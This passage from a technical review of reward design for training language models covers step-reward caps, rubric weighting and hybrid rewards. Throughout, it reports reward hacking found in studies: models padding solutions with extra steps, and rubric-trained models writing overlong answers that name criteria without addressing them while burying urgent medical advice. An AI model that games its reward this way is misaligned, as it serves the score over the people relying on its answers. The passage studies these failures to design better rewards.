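Another approach is to keep the sum but change the scores so that extra steps can't raise it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward* proposes two ways to do this. One caps the reward for each step. If the cap is zero, for example, no step can add to the total. The other uses differences between the rewards of adjacent steps, so most terms cancel in the sum, as in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts 0.3 when a solution repeats itself without reaching the right answer.

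Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derived the step rewards from the probability of a correct final answer. Their reward model estimates h<sub>t</sub>, the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that the earlier steps had not. The chance that a solution of T steps ends correctly, S, is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t), \qquad \log S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1-h_t)$$

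Each step's reward is log(1 − h<sub>t</sub>), where h<sub>t</sub> is the estimated chance that the step ruins the solution. The reward is never above zero. A harmless repetition with h<sub>t</sub> = 0 gets a reward of 0, while a step with a 20% chance of ruining the solution gets −0.22. If the estimates are right, maximising the total reward is the same as maximising the chance of a correct answer.

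In training without answer checks, ordinary step scores led to long, repetitive outputs and falling accuracy, but this method did not. It beat PURE on five of six benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 77.8% against PURE's 76.0%. The largest gap, 43.3% against 26.6%, comes from a test with only 30 questions.

All the training solutions had a label for the final answer, and the team varied how many also had a label for the first mistake. When the reward model picked from 128 solutions, its accuracy was 38.2% with no first-mistake labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, 55.0% with half and 56.6% with all. The step labels came from automatic continuations, so these results aren't evidence about human ratings, but a developer might get much of the benefit at lower cost by asking people to locate mistakes in only some solutions.

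Step scores can also serve as a backup to an answer check. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trains a model by comparing several solutions to the same problem. If the answer check rejects all of them, they all get zero and the model has nothing to learn from. This happened with 46% of one set of problems before training. *VeriGate* uses step scores only in these cases.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on the product of the step scores gave 14.2% accuracy on MATH-500, against 39.8% with answer checks alone. The product can therefore fail as a training reward too. Using the product only when all the solutions had failed brought accuracy back to 39.6%, and the full VeriGate method reached 41.6%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, all the methods scored within about a point of one another.

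For each step, VeriGate adds that step's score to all later scores, then compares the total with the average for the same problem. This cancels any inflation that affects every total equally, but it doesn't stop one padded solution from getting higher totals than the others. Much of the protection against padding therefore comes from using step scores rarely.

### Written criteria and their weights

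Outside mathematics, developers often use a rubric, a list of written criteria for a particular request. A judge, usually another language model, checks each criterion, and a formula adds up the results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question and compared two ways of using them. The explicit version computes

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

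where c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w<sub>j</sub> is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common error. In the implicit version, the judge reads all the criteria and then gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10.

Even with the weights, lesser criteria can together outweigh an essential one. Suppose a fever rubric has one essential criterion (the right dose), two important ones (fluids and warning signs) and one optional one (light clothing). An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets the other three criteria scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, while an answer that gives only the right dose scores 0.37.

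Gunjal and colleagues got the best results overall with the implicit version. On medical questions, it did up to 31% better than training on a 1-to-10 rating from a judge with no criteria. Criteria written by people worked about as well as those a language model wrote with a reference answer (34.8% and 35.9%), while those it wrote without one did worse (32.0%).

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the formula more directly by keeping the wording of the medical criteria fixed. A language model scored each answer on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of detailed criteria that the answer meets. Appropriateness is a score for whether the answer gets the main decision right, based on separate criteria from physicians. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

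| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall verdict on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

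Before training, the researchers could see the incentive by editing the model's answers and recalculating the reward. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper's own method, ProRubric, also groups the criteria, but it rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This amounts to a product within each group and a sum across groups. The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, almost the same as with the overall verdict. All these methods still left the model well below its untrained score, so changing the combination rule solved only part of the problem.

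The results also depend on the subject. In science, regrouping the original criteria or giving an overall verdict on them helped little. In writing, training on the weighted sum improved appropriateness. On a test of research questions, where breadth is part of the goal, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and judgments fixed and found that neither different weights nor grouping gave a consistent improvement. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the paper used rubrics to evaluate answers, not to train a model on the scores. As in mathematics, the combination rule seems to matter less for evaluating finished answers than for training.

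Several other 2026 proposals change how the criteria combine:

- *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) estimates each criterion's importance from the request, so that several minor or overlapping criteria don't outweigh an essential one.
- *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights can have unequal effects. If a judge's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for a correct dose but from 0.1 to 0.9 for a polite tone, tone counts four times as much. Its method adjusts and limits each score before adding them.
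- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer fails another criterion on which it depends.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

The last rule would correctly reject fever answer A. But if every answer to a difficult question fails an essential criterion, they all get zero, and the model can't learn which came closest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem from merging all the criteria into one group, after which every answer in a set received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets.

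### Using part scores to support a holistic reward

A judge who reads the criteria before giving an overall verdict already combines the two approaches, because the criteria show which parts matter and the judge can still treat one error as decisive. Gunjal and colleagues found that language-model judges of every size were better at recognising the preferred answer when they had the criteria, and that the smallest judges gained most. Human raters may benefit too, as they seemed to in Hosking and colleagues' study when they looked for errors before giving overall scores. But the experiments with language models don't show how accurately people would apply the criteria.

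Another hybrid uses part scores only to choose training examples. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) scored answers to questions about images against weighted criteria, then paired better answers with worse ones. The better answer had to meet all the essential criteria, with at most one partial failure. The worse one had to fail an essential criterion or partly fail two, and its total had to be clearly lower. The model then learned from these preferences between whole answers. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 81.1 to 82.7, whereas choosing pairs by their final answers lowered it to 75.8. Because the totals affect only which pairs the model trains on, it has less room to exploit the sum than if it were rewarded for the total directly.

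*ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added part scores to a holistic reward only when the holistic reward was already high. It used Wu and colleagues' questions and factuality model, which was trained on human labels of sentences. The factuality scores of an answer's sentences counted only if its holistic reward was in roughly the top 30%, so a bad answer couldn't make up for its faults by adding true sentences.

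GPT-3.5 compared the resulting answers, and comparisons whose result changed with the order of the answers were excluded. The hybrid beat the holistic reward alone in 59% of the remaining comparisons and a plain weighted sum in 54%, but the 54% figure varied too much between training runs to establish a difference. The factuality reward alone did about as well as the hybrid. It also produced the longest answers, averaging 117 tokens against 88 for the holistic reward and 98 for the hybrid, as one would expect from a reward that increases with each true sentence.

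Lai and colleagues chose factuality because it disagreed with the holistic reward less often than relevance, completeness or length did. This avoids conflicting signals but could discard the most useful ratings. A part score that often disagrees with the holistic reward may be noisy, or it may reflect errors that holistic raters overlook. A developer can have experts check a sample of the disagreements to find out which.
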